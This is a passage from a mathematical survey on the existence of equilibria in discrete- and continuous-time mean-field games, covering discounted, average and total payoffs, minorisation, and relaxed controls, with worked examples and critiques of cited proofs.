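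The same trick works whenever some function $V \ge 0$ grows by at most a constant per period, so that $\int V(y)\,p(dy \mid x,a,\mu) \le V(x) + b$. For the weight $K + V$ we then have

$$K + V(x) + b \le \left(1 + \frac{b}{K}\right)(K + V(x)),$$

so $\alpha \le 1 + b/K$, and a large enough $K$ covers any $\beta < 1$.

A constant $K$ does not help if the state itself grows geometrically. If the next state is $1.2x + a + z$, the expected square grows by a factor of 1.44 in high states, so $\alpha$ exceeds 1.44 for every $K$ and the theorem covers only $\beta < 0.694$. This restriction cannot be relaxed here. Shocks sometimes carry a player so far out that no action between $-1$ and $1$ can bring her back, and for $\beta \ge 0.694$ her expected discounted cost is infinite whatever she does.

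The weight must also suit the way in which the population enters the cost. Suppose that being far from 0 is more expensive when the others are spread out, so that the cost is

$$\left(1 + \int y^2\,\mu(dy)\right)x^2 + a^2.$$

With $w = 100 + x^2$, the second moment of the population at date $t$ is at most $\alpha^t M$, so $\gamma = \alpha$ and the discounting condition becomes $\alpha^2\beta < 1$, or $\beta < 0.955$. But the theorem does not apply, because the cost is not continuous, for the same reason as the average state in the previous section. If a share $1/n^2$ of players is at $n$ and the rest are at 0, the second moment is 1 for every $n$, but it is zero in the weak limit. All these distributions satisfy the bound on the average weight, so the discontinuity occurs inside the compact set.

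A weight that grows faster than $x^2$ solves the problem, because under a common bound on the fourth moment, weak convergence implies convergence of the second moment. Take $w = K + x^4$. The second moment is at most the square root of the fourth, so now $\gamma = \sqrt{\alpha}$. The expected fourth power of the next state is at most $x^4 + 27.3$, so $\alpha \le 1 + 27.3/K$. With $K = 10{,}000$, the condition $\alpha^{3/2}\beta < 1$ holds for all $\beta$ up to about 0.995. This weight requires the initial distribution to have a finite fourth moment. The assumption requires continuity on the set of all distributions, where the second moment may be infinite, but the proof uses continuity only under the moment bounds.

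Saldi and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a model in which the next state is $F(x,a,\mu) + g(x,a)z$, where $F$ is the population average of a bounded function. They use the weight $1 + x^2$ and get the condition $\alpha^2\beta < 1$. They avoid the problem with second moments by assuming that, for players in any bounded range of states, the cost caused by one other player is bounded, however far away that other player is. Their assumption $g(x,a)^2 \le Lx^2$ rules out any noise at $x = 0$, which they surely did not intend. The weaker bound $L(1+x^2)$ also works, with $\alpha = 1 + \|f\|^2 + L$, where $\|f\|$ is the bound on the averaged function. If $g$ is bounded, as in many applications, the weight $K + x^2$ again allows every discount factor when $\gamma = 1$.

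### Why the proof needs no invariant distribution

The distribution in a stationary equilibrium must reproduce itself, so an existence proof needs a moment bound that is preserved from one period to the next. When the population changes over time, the bound may become looser every period. In the example with $w = 100 + x^2$ and all players starting at 0, the set $\Xi$ allows a second moment of almost 900 after 100 periods, although the true second moment never exceeds 6. The proof still works with these loose bounds because compactness holds at each date and discounting controls the distant future.

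The theorem therefore covers games without any stationary equilibrium. In the game where every player moves up one state each period, for example, the path $\delta_0, \delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$ is an equilibrium. A more interesting case is the quality ladder with $\theta = 2$, which had no stationary equilibrium because firms in high states want to grow without limit. Quality rises by at most one level per period, so with $w(x) = (50+x)^3$ we have $\alpha \le 1.02^3 \approx 1.061$. Revenue is at most a multiple of $w$ and depends on rivals through a second moment, which is continuous under a bound on the third. With $\beta = 0.9$, $\alpha\beta \approx 0.955$, and an equilibrium exists along a path from every initial distribution with a finite third moment. (The cost is negative here, but the proof works as long as its absolute value satisfies the growth bound.)

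For a stationary equilibrium we need a stronger drift condition. Suppose that

$$\int_X V(y)\,p(dy \mid x,a,\mu) \le \lambda V(x) + b \quad \text{with } \lambda < 1,$$

for all $x$, $a$ and $\mu$, where $V$ is continuous and nonnegative and every set $\{V \le m\}$ is compact. If the average of $V$ is at most $b/(1-\lambda)$ today, it is at most $\lambda b/(1-\lambda) + b = b/(1-\lambda)$ tomorrow. The distributions that satisfy this bound form a compact convex set which the one-period map sends into itself, and the argument above then gives a stationary equilibrium. In our example $x^2/4 + |x| + 2 \le x^2/2 + 3$, so $V(x) = x^2$ satisfies the condition with $\lambda = 1/2$ and $b = 3$, and a stationary equilibrium exists in which the second moment is at most 6. The condition must hold for every action, including those that players would never choose. Adlakha and colleagues assume less, which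 is why they had to study optimal behaviour in high states.

Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2025) study how equilibria along a path relate to stationary ones. They take equilibria of games that end at date $T$ and let $T$ grow. On compact state and action spaces, every limit of these equilibria is an equilibrium along a path of the infinite game. This helps with computation, because finding an infinite path directly means solving infinitely many equations at once. The path can still oscillate forever, and it leads to a stationary equilibrium only under further conditions.

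### Hidden states and risk aversion

Two extensions keep the structure of the proof. Each of them assumes bounded costs and adds one difficulty.

In *Approximate Nash Equilibria in Partially Observed Stochastic Games with Mean-Field Interactions* (Saldi, Başar and Raginsky, 2017), players see only a noisy signal of their own state, and the signal's distribution may depend on the population. The usual remedy is to treat a player's belief, the conditional distribution of her state given her past signals and actions, as her new state. Her cost is then the average of $c$ under her belief, the average of $w$ under her belief is a weight function with the same $\alpha$, and the population distribution is the average of all players' beliefs.

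The difficulty is to prove that the transitions between beliefs are continuous in the population path, because beliefs follow from Bayes' rule and the kernel has no simple formula. The theorem assumes that the distribution of signals is continuous in total variation, since weak continuity is not enough. For example, suppose that a player's state is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and that her signal is $s$ times her state, where the number $s$ depends on the population. If $s = 1/n$, the signal reveals her state completely, however large $n$ is, but if $s = 0$, it reveals nothing. As $n \to \infty$, the signals converge weakly to the signal for $s = 0$, but the beliefs do not converge to the belief for $s = 0$. Adding normal noise of a fixed size to the signal restores continuity in total variation.

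The second extension, by Saldi, Başar and Raginsky (2018), in *Discrete-time Risk-sensitive Mean-field Games*, concerns players who minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\rho\sum_{t=0}^\infty \beta^t c(x_t,a_t,\mu_t)\right)\right], \qquad \rho > 0.$$

For small $\rho$ this amounts to minimising the expected discounted cost plus $\rho/2$ times its variance. The Bellman operator now multiplies where it used to add:

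$$(T_t u)(x) = \min_{a \in A}\left[e^{\rho\beta^t c(x,a,\mu_t)}\int_X u(y)\,p(dy \mid x,a,\mu_t)\right].$$

It is not a contraction, since the exponential factor is at least 1 and can magnify differences between functions. The proof uses discounting directly instead. If costs are at most $\bar c$, all costs after date $n$ together add at most $\rho\,\beta^{n+1}\bar c/(1-\beta)$ to the exponent. The value functions of the problem that stops at date $n$ therefore converge uniformly to those of the infinite problem, with an error of at most

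$$\beta^{n+1}\,\frac{\rho\,\bar c}{1-\beta}\,e^{\rho\bar c/(1-\beta)}.$$

With $\bar c = \rho = 1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, this bound falls below 0.01 after 161 periods. The bound does not depend on the population path, so it can replace the contraction in the proof that the value functions converge. The proof that the graph is closed has the same faulty interchange of limits as the proof in the risk-neutral case, and using the truncated loss fixes it here too.

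The exponent also shows that a player at date $t$ behaves as if her risk aversion were $\rho\beta^t$. She becomes almost risk-neutral over time, so her best strategy can change from one date to the next even if the population does not. The path formulation therefore suits risk-sensitive players better than the stationary one.

*Partially Observed Discrete-Time Risk-Sensitive Mean Field Games* (2020) combines the two extensions. It first turns the multiplicative cost into an additive one, which makes costs and transitions depend on the date. In *Discrete-time average-cost mean-field games on Polish spaces* (2019), players minimize their long-run average cost. Because there is no discounting to limit the effect of the distant future, the proof needs a different optimality equation.

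## Long-run average and total payoffs

Every proof so far relied on discounting, which made the Bellman operator a contraction and limited the effect of the distant future. For phones that share a radio channel, or cars on a road network, a discount factor is often hard to justify. Modellers then use the long-run average payoff

$$J_\mu(x,\pi) = \limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}_x\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(x_t,a_t,\mu),$$

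or, if players have finite lives, the total payoff over a lifetime. A stationary equilibrium is still a strategy and a distribution that satisfy optimality and consistency.

### What goes wrong without discounting

The optimality equation for average payoffs is

$$\rho + h(x) = \max_{a}\left[r(x,a,\mu) + \int_X h(y)\,p(dy \mid x,a,\mu)\right],$$

where $\rho$ is the best average payoff and $h(x)$ measures the advantage of starting in $x$. If we add a constant to $h$, the right-hand side rises by the same constant. Functions that differ by a constant therefore stay equally far apart, and Banach's theorem does not apply.

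The equation also contains a single number $\rho$, so it can hold only if the best average payoff is the same from every starting state. Whether this is true can depend on the population. Suppose state 1 gives a payoff of 1 per period and state 0 gives 0. A player in state 1 stays there, and a player in state 0 moves to state 1 with probability $|m - 1/2|$, where $m$ is the share of players in state 1. A player who starts in state 0 eventually reaches state 1 and earns 1 on average, unless $m = 1/2$, in which case she stays in state 0 and earns 0. The best average payoff from state 0 therefore jumps at $m = 1/2$, although payoffs and transitions are continuous in $m$.

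The jump disappears under discounting, because if the player moves up with probability $\varepsilon$, her discounted payoff, multiplied by $1-\beta$, is $\beta\varepsilon/(1-\beta+\beta\varepsilon)$, which is continuous in $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is 0.08 for $\beta = 0.9$ and 0.91 for $\beta = 0.999$, so the function becomes steeper near $\varepsilon = 0$ as the player becomes more patient.

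Such a jump can rule out an equilibrium. *Stationary Anonymous Sequential Games with Undiscounted Rewards* (Więcek and Altman, 2014) gives an example in which the payoffs in states 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 1 and 0. Players decide only in state 1, where they may take shelter, which moves them to state 2 with probability $1/4$. They return from state 2 to state 1 with probability $1/2$. Let $s$ be the share of all players who are in state 1 and take shelter, and let $q = \max(0, 1-4s)$. Players in state 1 move to state 3 with probability $3q/4$, and players in state 3 return to state 1 with probability $q/2$.

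- If $s < 1/4$, a player who takes shelter with probability $b$ earns $(4+b)/(5+b)$ on average. This increases with $b$, so everyone takes shelter. But then a third of the players are in state 1, and $s = 1/3$.
- If $s \ge 1/4$, nobody in state 1 can fall to state 3. Staying in state 1 forever pays 2 per period, so nobody takes shelter, and $s = 0$.

The average-payoff game has no stationary equilibrium, but the discounted game does. For $\beta \ge 0.8$, players in state 1 are indifferent when $q = 4(1-\beta)/\beta$. For $\beta = 0.99$, 68% of the players in state 1 take shelter and $s \approx 0.24$. As $\beta$ tends to 1, the share taking shelter tends to $5/7$ and $s$ tends to $1/4$. But at $s = 1/4$ there is no danger and shelter is pointless, so the limit of the discounted equilibria is not an equilibrium of the average-payoff game.

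### Finite state spaces that stay connected

Więcek and Altman rule out such jumps for finite sets of states and actions. They assume that payoffs and transitions are continuous in the population's state-action distribution $\tau$. They also assume that the states split into two sets, $S_0$ and $S_1$. Players leave the states in $S_0$ for good whatever they do, and for every $\tau$ some strategy leads with positive probability from any state in $S_1$ to any other. Under these assumptions a stationary equilibrium exists.

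The main step is to show that the best average payoff $G(\tau)$, which no longer depends on the starting state, is continuous. Let $\tau_n \to \tau$. Optimal strategies against $\tau_n$ and their invariant distributions have a convergent subsequence, and the limiting strategy earns $\lim G(\tau_n)$ against $\tau$, so $G(\tau)$ is at least as large. For the reverse inequality, take an optimal strategy against $\tau$ and a set $S^*$ of states that it never leaves and in which it earns $G(\tau)$. Outside $S^*$, replace it with a strategy that leads to $S^*$. The transition probabilities of the combined strategy are continuous in the population, so its invariant distributions against $\tau_n$ converge to the one against $\tau$, and its payoff against $\tau_n$ converges to $G(\tau)$.

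Więcek and Altman let the strategy outside $S^*$ vary with $n$. This leaves a gap, because the probability of reaching $S^*$ could then shrink to zero. The gap closes if we use the strategy that works for the limit $\tau$. In the repaired proof, the split into $S_0$ and $S_1$ can also change with $\tau$.

The rest of the proof uses the set of all state-action distributions $\tau'$ that are invariant when players face $\tau$ and satisfy

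$$\sum_{x,a}\tau'(x,a)\,r(x,a,\tau) = G(\tau).$$

These conditions are linear in $\tau'$, so the set is convex, and the graph is closed because $G$ is continuous. The Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem gives an equilibrium.

### Minorisation

On larger state spaces, the usual assumption is minorisation. There is a measure $\lambda$ on $X$, with total mass $\lambda(X)$ strictly between 0 and 1, such that

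$$p(B \mid x,a,\mu) \ge \lambda(B) \quad \text{for all } x, a, \mu \text{ and } B.$$

We can then think of the player as restarting each period with probability $\lambda(X)$ from a state drawn from $\lambda/\lambda(X)$, regardless of her current state and action. Otherwise she moves according to the rest of the kernel.

*Discrete-time average-cost mean-field games on Polish spaces* uses this to recover a contraction. Written for payoffs instead of costs, the operator is

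$$(T_\mu u)(x) = \max_a\left[r(x,a,\mu) + \int_X u\,dp(\cdot \mid x,a,\mu) - \int_X u\,d\lambda\right].$$

Since $p - \lambda$ is a nonnegative measure of mass $1-\lambda(X)$, $T_\mu$ shrinks distances by a factor of at most $1-\lambda(X)$. Its fixed point $h_\mu$ is the best expected total payoff before the next restart. Moving $\int h_\mu\,d\lambda$ to the other side gives the optimality equation with $\rho_\mu = \int h_\mu\,d\lambda$. Summing this equation over $n$ periods shows that no strategy earns more than $n\rho_\mu$ plus a bounded amount, so $\rho_\mu$ is the best average payoff. The argument for discounted payoffs, with $1-\lambda(X)$ in place of $\beta$, shows that $h_\mu$ and $\rho_\mu$ are continuous in $\mu$.

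The epidemic game satisfies the condition. Infected players recover with probability 0.2, and susceptible ones escape infection with probability at least 0.2, so $\lambda$ can put mass 0.2 on the susceptible state. Suppose distancing lowers a player's payoff by 0.7. With $\beta = 0.9$ there was an equilibrium in which 75% were infected and everyone socialised. This is not an equilibrium with average payoffs, because patient players care more about avoiding infection. Instead, there is an equilibrium in which $7/12$ of the players are infected and 60% of the susceptible ones socialise. In this equilibrium $h = -3.5$ for susceptible players and $h = -5$ for infected players, and $\rho = 0.2 \times (-3.5) = -0.7$. Socialising leads to infection with probability $0.8 \times 7/12 \approx 0.467$, so the expected loss from it is $0.467 \times 1.5 \approx 0.7$, the same as from distancing. The infection-free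 equilibrium remains.

Minorisation also implies uniform ergodicity. If we fix the strategy and the population, the total variation distance between the distributions of two players who start in different states falls each period to at most $1-\lambda(X)$ times its previous value. Each strategy therefore has exactly one invariant distribution against each fixed $\mu$. The same paper claims that each strategy also has only one stationary population when the kernel responds to that population. The epidemic game is a counterexample, since infected shares of 0 and 0.75 are both stationary if everyone socialises. The existence proof does not use the claim.

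The theorem covers Polish state spaces, compact action sets, bounded continuous payoffs and weakly continuous kernels. On a non-compact space it also needs a drift condition,

$$\int_X w(y)\,p(dy \mid x,a,\mu) \le \alpha\,w(x) + \int_X w\,d\lambda, \qquad \alpha < 1,$$

where $w$ plays the role of $V$ in the condition that gave stationary equilibria under discounting. It yields a compact set of distributions in the same way. From there the proof is the Jovanovic–Rosenthal argument with the loss $\rho_\mu + h_\mu(x) - r - \int h_\mu\,dp$. The closed-graph step has the same faulty interchange of limits as in the discounted case, and the same repair works.

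*Discrete-time ergodic mean-field games with average reward on compact spaces* (Więcek, 2020) uses the ergodic properties of the Markov chains that strategies generate instead of the optimality equation. *Learning Mean-Field Games with Discounted and Average Costs* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2023) proves that, under its conditions, the map whose fixed points are equilibria is a contraction, which also gives a learning algorithm.

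### Checking the condition

With finitely many states, let $\lambda(y)$ be the smallest value of $p(y \mid x,a,\mu)$ over all $x$, $a$ and $\mu$. Minorisation holds if some $\lambda(y)$ is positive, meaning that players can reach $y$ in one step from any state, whatever the action and $\mu$. If the kernel has a density, $\lambda(y)$ is the lowest density at $y$.

| Game | Largest $\lambda$ | Average-payoff equilibrium |
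|---|---|---|
| Two locations | 0.2 on each location | exists, contraction factor 0.6 |
| Epidemic | 0.2 on the susceptible state | exists, factor 0.8 |
| Phone batteries | none | exists by Więcek and Altman's theorem |
| Capacity competition, price $13-m$ | none | exists by direct calculation |
| Three states with shelter | none | does not exist |

In the battery game, also from Więcek and Altman, phones choose how much power to transmit with. A full battery becomes almost empty, then empty, and an empty battery is full again one period later. An almost empty battery is never full in the next period, so no state is within one step of all the others. But the states form a cycle, so they stay connected.

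In the capacity model, a firm at 8 that invests 4 moves to 8 or 10, while a firm at 9 that invests the same amount moves to 8.5 or 10.5, so the two distributions have no point in common. The optimality equation still has the solution $h(x) = 2Px$, where $P$ is the price. Firms invest $2P$, so the average capacity $m$ satisfies $m = 2 + 4(13-m)$. This gives $m = 10.8$, compared with 10 when $\beta = 0.8$.

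Random exit guarantees minorisation. If each firm exits with probability 0.1 and an entrant replaces it, $\lambda$ is 0.1 times the distribution of entrants. The average payoff then includes the profits of the firm's successors.

Minorisation fails on the integers whenever players move by a bounded number of steps. *Mean Field Games with Ergodic cost for Discrete Time Markov Processes* (Biswas, 2015) requires it only on a compact set $C$. Outside $C$, some function $V \ge 1$ must fall on average by a fixed percentage each period, whatever the player does. For example, suppose players above 0 drop a level with probability at least 0.9, and no player rises a level with probability above 0.1. Then $V(x) = 3^x$ falls by at least 40% on average above 0, and we can take $C = \{0\}$. Payoffs may be unbounded if they grow more slowly than $V$, but transitions must not depend on the population.

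Biswas's theorem allows the state space to be any countable union of compact sets, but another assumption almost confines it to discrete spaces. The stationary strategies must form a compact metric space, and the expected value of any bounded continuous function of the next state and action must be jointly continuous in the starting state and the strategy. Biswas considers this natural, while Saldi and colleagues think such conditions are too strong to hold under reasonable assumptions. A short argument supports Saldi and colleagues. Let $x$ be a limit of other states, and consider the strategy that takes action $a$ at $x$ and $b$ everywhere else. Continuity in the starting state forces $a$ and $b$ to have the same effect on the next state at $x$. Actions therefore could not influence transitions at all on a continuum of states, though the assumption is harmless on the integers.

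### Total payoffs and the entry of new players

A total payoff need not exist if players can live forever. For example, if a player alternates between a state with payoff 1 and one with payoff $-1$, her running total alternates between 1 and 0. Więcek and Altman therefore add a state $s^*$ for dead players. A player collects payoffs until she reaches $s^*$, and later a newborn player takes her place, starting in a state drawn from a given distribution. In a stationary population, as many players are born as die in each period.

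Their theorem for finite states and actions assumes that there is a number $p_0 > 0$ such that, from every state and under every strategy and population, a player dies within $|S|-1$ periods with probability at least $p_0$. Here $|S|$ is the number of states, including $s^*$. Her expected lifetime is then at most $(|S|-1)/p_0$, and total payoffs are continuous in the strategy and the population.

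For example, suppose that living players choose between a safe job, with a 10% risk of death per period, and a dangerous one, with a 50% risk. The dangerous job pays 3, and the safe job pays $1 - 0.8s$ if a share $s$ of the population does it. Dead players are replaced after one period. Always choosing the dangerous job earns 6 over a lifetime and always choosing the safe one earns $10(1-0.8s)$, so players are indifferent if $s = 0.5$. In equilibrium, 80% of the population is alive, 62.5% of the living choose the safe job, and 20% of the population dies and is replaced every period.

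If players maximised the average payoff over all their successive lives, they would all choose the dangerous job, which yields 2 per period, while the safe one yields at most 0.91.

For the fixed-point theorem, the set of optimal state-action distributions must be convex, which is not obvious because strategies also change how long players live. Więcek and Altman use renewal theory, which relates averages over time to averages over lives. If a stationary state-action distribution $\tau'$ has a share $\tau'(s^*)$ of dead players, who wait $D$ periods on average to be replaced, the expected total payoff of a life is

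$$\frac{D}{\tau'(s^*)}\sum_{x \ne s^*,\,a}\tau'(x,a)\,r(x,a,\tau).$$

In the example this is $(0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 3)/0.2 = 6$. Setting the expression equal to the best total payoff and multiplying by $\tau'(s^*)$ gives an equation linear in $\tau'$.

### Several populations

Więcek extends the results for discounted and total payoffs to several populations, such as buyers and sellers, each with its own states, payoffs and transition kernel. Each population's payoffs and transitions may depend on the state-action distributions of all populations. The proof uses a fixed point in the product of the sets used for each population.

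For total payoffs on unbounded spaces, the expected time players are alive after date $T$, weighted by a function $w$ of the state, must tend to zero as $T$ grows, uniformly over strategies. This condition lets us turn the problem into a discounted one. Take $w = 1$ and let $\zeta(x)$ be the longest expected remaining lifetime that a player in state $x$ can achieve, with upper bound $L$. One period later, the expected value of $\zeta$ is at most $\zeta(x) - 1 \le (1-1/L)\,\zeta(x)$. Dividing payoffs and values by $\zeta$ gives a discounted problem with $\beta = 1 - 1/L$. In the example with two jobs, $L = 10$ and $\beta = 0.9$.

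Więcek's stationary theorems need repair on unbounded spaces. If payoffs are bounded, he sets the weight function $w = 1$, so every distribution satisfies the moment bound. The game in which every player moves up one state each period then satisfies his assumptions for discounted payoffs but has no stationary distribution. If payoffs are unbounded, he assumes $\int w\,dp(\cdot \mid x,a,\tau) \le w(x)$ with no added constant. The average of $w/(1+w)$ is constant in a stationary population, and because this function is increasing and strictly concave in $w$, the assumption implies that the weight of each player's state never changes.

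For discounted payoffs, the drift condition $\lambda V + b$ of the previous section solves both problems. For total payoffs, bounding the average weight of newborn players is enough for tightness, because the total weight a player contributes over a lifetime is bounded. Więcek also states a theorem for total payoffs along a population path, but its conditions require the weight to shrink by a fixed factor on average from every state, which is impossible where the weight is lowest.

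Więcek leaves average payoffs with several populations to later work. The contraction argument applies to each population separately if each has its own $\lambda$ and drift condition, and the fixed-point argument then works on the product of the compact sets. Treating the population as part of the state, as we did with permanent types, doesn't work here because players never change population, so no single $\lambda$ can lie below all transitions.

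## Continuous time

When players can act at every instant, the population path has a continuum of dates. Convergence at each date is enough for compactness in discrete time but not here, so a proof must also limit how quickly the population can move. The rest of the argument has the same structure as in discrete time.

### The problem and two ways to write it

The state $X_t \in \mathbb{R}^d$ of a player follows the stochastic differential equation

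$$dX_t = b_t\,dt + \sigma_t\,dW_t,$$

where $W$ is a Brownian motion private to her. The drift $b_t$ and the volatility $\sigma_t$ are given functions $b$ and $\sigma$ of the date, her state, the population $\mu_t$ and her action $\alpha_t$, in that order. Given a population path $(\mu_t)$, she maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[g(X_T,\mu_T) + \int_0^T f_t\,dt\right],$$

where $g$ is a final payoff and the running payoff $f_t$ is a function $f$ of the same four arguments. In equilibrium her control is optimal and $\mu_t$ is the distribution of $X_t$ at every date.

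Lasry and Lions express the two conditions as partial differential equations. In the simplest case the drift is the action, $\sigma$ is a positive constant and the payoff is $F(x,\mu_t) - |\alpha|^2/2$. The value function $v$ then solves the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation

$$-\partial_t v - \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\Delta v - \tfrac12|Dv|^2 = F(x,\mu_t), \qquad v(T,x) = g(x,\mu_T),$$

and the best action is the gradient $Dv(t,x)$. The population follows the Fokker–Planck equation

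$$\partial_t\mu_t - \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\Delta\mu_t + \operatorname{div}(\mu_t\,Dv) = 0,$$

starting from the given $\mu_0$. Each equation needs the other's solution, and because they run in opposite directions in time, we cannot step through them together.

The probabilistic approach is to find a fixed point of the map that takes a population path to the distributions over time of a state controlled optimally given that path. The unknown can also be a single probability distribution on the space of continuous paths, whose marginal at date $t$ is $\mu_t$.

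### Schauder's theorem with smoothing

Suppose that $F(x,\mu) = \int\varphi(x-y)\,\mu(dy)$ for a smooth function $\varphi$ with bounded derivatives, and that $g$ has the same form. Both payoffs are then smooth in $x$ even if all players are at the same point, and the bounds on their derivatives do not depend on $\mu$.

Let $L$ be a bound on the slope of both payoffs. Two players who start at $x$ and $y$, meet the same shocks and take the same actions always stay $|x-y|$ apart, so their payoffs differ by at most $(T+1)L|x-y|$. The slope of $v$ is therefore at most $\ell = (T+1)L$, no player wants to move faster than $\ell$, and

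$$\mathbb{E}|X_t - X_s| \le \ell\,|t-s| + \sigma\sqrt{d\,|t-s|}.$$

Consider the population paths that start at $\mu_0$, satisfy a common bound on second moments, and move between dates $s$ and $t$ by at most the right-hand side. As in the capacity example, we measure movement by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance players must travel. These paths form a convex set. The set is compact by the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, which says that functions of time are relatively compact if they are equicontinuous and take their values in one compact set. If $\mu^n \to \mu$ in this set, the payoffs converge uniformly, and so do the value functions. The second derivatives of the value functions have a common bound, so their gradients also converge, as do the best actions and the paths those actions generate. Schauder's theorem then gives an equilibrium. This argument fails if $F$ depends on the density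 of players at exactly $x$, although partial differential equations can handle such cases by other estimates.

Noise can provide smoothing when the payoff is discontinuous. *A rank-based mean field game in the strong formulation* (Bayraktar and Zhang, 2016) studies a contest in which players start at 0, choose their drift $a$ at cost $ca^2$, and receive $R(X_T, F_\mu(X_T))$ at the end. $F_\mu(x)$ is the share of players who finish at or below $x$, and $R$ is bounded, continuous and nondecreasing. The reward is not continuous in $\mu$ under weak convergence. If everyone else finishes at $1/n$, a player who finishes at 0 is last for every $n$, but in the limit she ties with everyone.

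The substitution $u = e^{\kappa v}$ with $\kappa = 1/(2c\sigma^2)$ turns the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation into the heat equation. From the explicit solution, Bayraktar and Zhang bound the total effort whatever the population does, which gives compactness, and then prove continuity by estimating how far two optimal paths can drift apart. There is a shorter proof. Let $\gamma$ be the normal density with variance $\sigma^2T$, which is the density of the final state if nobody makes an effort. Under the best response to $\mu$, the density of the final state is

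$$\frac{e^{\kappa R(y,F_\mu(y))}\,\gamma(y)}{\int e^{\kappa R(z,F_\mu(z))}\,\gamma(z)\,dz}.$$

If $\mu_k \to \mu$ weakly, then $F_{\mu_k}(y) \to F_\mu(y)$ at all but countably many points $y$. Those points do not affect the integral, so these densities converge. They are all at most $e^{\kappa(\max R - \min R)}\gamma$, which gives compactness.

For the reward $R(x,r) = r$ we can even solve for the equilibrium. The density of the final state is then $F'$, which is proportional to $e^{\kappa F}\gamma$, and integrating gives

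$$F(y) = -\frac1\kappa\ln\!\big(1-(1-e^{-\kappa})\,G(y)\big),$$

where $G$ is the distribution function of $\gamma$. With $c = \sigma = T = 1$, competition raises the average final position from 0 to 0.14.

### Changing probabilities instead of paths

In the contest, every distribution that can arise has a bounded density with respect to one reference distribution. Carmona and Lacker (2013), in *A probabilistic weak formulation of mean field games and applications*, base a general proof on densities of this kind. They fix a process with no drift, $dX_t = \sigma(t,X)\,dW_t$, and let a control change the probabilities of its paths instead of the paths themselves. The control multiplies the reference probability $P$ by the density

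$$L = \exp\left(\int_0^T\theta_t\cdot dW_t - \frac12\int_0^T|\theta_t|^2\,dt\right), \qquad \theta_t = \sigma^{-1}b(t,X,\mu,\alpha_t).$$

By Girsanov's theorem, $X$ has drift $b$ under the new probability. If $|\theta_t| \le B$, then $\mathbb{E}[L^2] \le e^{B^2T}$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the new probability $Q$ of any event $E$ by

$$Q(E) \le e^{B^2T/2}\sqrt{P(E)}.$$

With $B = T = 1$, a compact set of paths that has probability 0.9999 under $P$ has probability at least 0.983 under every control and every population, so tightness needs no moment bound on the population. Densities with bounded second moments are also compact under a stronger notion of convergence than weak convergence, in which the average of every bounded measurable function converges. Payoffs can therefore be discontinuous in the player's own state.

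Carmona and Lacker prove existence under these conditions:

- the action set is compact and convex;
- $\sigma$ is invertible and depends on neither the action nor the population, and $\sigma^{-1}b$ is bounded;
- drift and payoffs are continuous in the action and the population, for the stronger convergence;
- for every vector $z$, the actions that maximise $f + z\cdot\sigma^{-1}b$ form a convex set.

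The last condition holds if the drift is affine in the action and the payoff is concave in it, not necessarily strictly. Payoffs may depend on the distribution of other players' actions through a separate term that does not affect a player's own best action. This covers models in which traders' combined orders move a price.

Drift and payoffs may also depend on the history of the state, which relaxes the condition on $\sigma$. In a model of flocking birds, for example, each bird controls its acceleration, and noise acts only on its velocity. Velocity alone can serve as the state, because position is the integral of past velocity. The condition still excludes deterministic motion, and a drift of $-x$ on the whole line with constant noise. It excludes controlled volatility for the more basic reason that a diffusion's path reveals its volatility. Two different constant volatilities therefore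 produce distributions on paths with no overlap, and neither has a density with respect to the other.

### Relaxed controls

*Mean field games via controlled martingale problems* (Lacker, 2014) allows degenerate and controlled noise by using relaxed controls, the continuous-time form of randomised strategies. A relaxed control assigns to each date a probability distribution $q_t$ over actions.

Relaxed controls are needed because a player may have no optimal ordinary control. Suppose that she starts at 0, moves without noise at velocity $\alpha_t \in [-1,1]$, and receives $\int_0^T(\alpha_t^2 - X_t^2)\,dt$. If she switches between $1$ and $-1$ at intervals of $1/n$, she stays within $1/n$ of 0 and earns almost $T$ for large $n$. No ordinary control earns exactly $T$, since she would have to move at full speed while staying at 0. A game in which every player faces this problem therefore has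 no equilibrium in ordinary controls. The relaxed control that puts probability $1/2$ on each of $1$ and $-1$ has zero drift and earns $T$. If we treat relaxed controls as measures $q_t(da)\,dt$ on $[0,T]\times A$, the switching controls converge weakly to this one. The set of these measures is compact whenever $A$ is.

Relaxed controls reduce to ordinary ones if, for all $t$, $x$ and $\mu$, the set

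$$K(t,x,\mu) = \{(b,\ \sigma\sigma^\top,\ z) : a \in A,\ z \le f(t,x,\mu,a)\},$$

with $b$ and $\sigma$ evaluated at $(t,x,\mu,a)$, is convex. For any mixture of actions there is then a single action with the same drift and variance and at least the same payoff. In the example, mixing $1$ and $-1$ gives drift 0 and earns 1 from the term $\alpha^2$, whereas the only action with drift 0 earns nothing from it. Replacing $\alpha^2$ by $-\alpha^2$ makes $K$ convex. More generally, $K$ is convex if the action does not affect the noise, $A$ is convex, the drift is affine in the action and the payoff is concave.

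If the action is the volatility $a$ itself, the payoff must be concave in the variance $a^2$. Suppose $a \in [1,3]$ and the payoff is $-a$. An equal mixture of 1 and 3 has variance 5 and payoff $-2$, while the single action $\sqrt5$ has the same variance and payoff $-\sqrt5 \approx -2.24$, so the payoff is not concave in $a^2$. The payoff $-a^2$ is linear in the variance, so it satisfies the condition.

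### Lacker's theorem

Lacker proves that a relaxed equilibrium exists under the following assumptions. Drift, volatility and payoffs are continuous in the state, the population and the action, where convergence of populations means weak convergence together with convergence of the moment of order $p \ge 1$. Drift and volatility are also Lipschitz in the state, and drift and variance satisfy growth bounds. Payoffs may grow like $|x|^p$, but the cost of an action must grow like $|a|^{p'}$ with $p' > p$, and $\mu_0$ must have a finite moment of order $p'$.

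Lacker first takes bounded $b$ and $\sigma$ and a compact $A$.

1. The unknown is the joint distribution of the relaxed control and the path. It is feasible against $\mu$ if, for every smooth $\varphi$ that vanishes outside a bounded set,
$$\varphi(X_t) - \int_0^t\!\int_A\Big[b\cdot D\varphi + \tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}(\sigma\sigma^\top D^2\varphi)\Big](s,X_s,\mu_s,a)\,q_s(da)\,ds$$
is a martingale, a process with zero expected change from any date on. This controlled martingale problem plays the role of the consistency condition for state-action distributions. Feasibility and expected payoff are linear in the joint distribution, so the optimal ones form a convex set.
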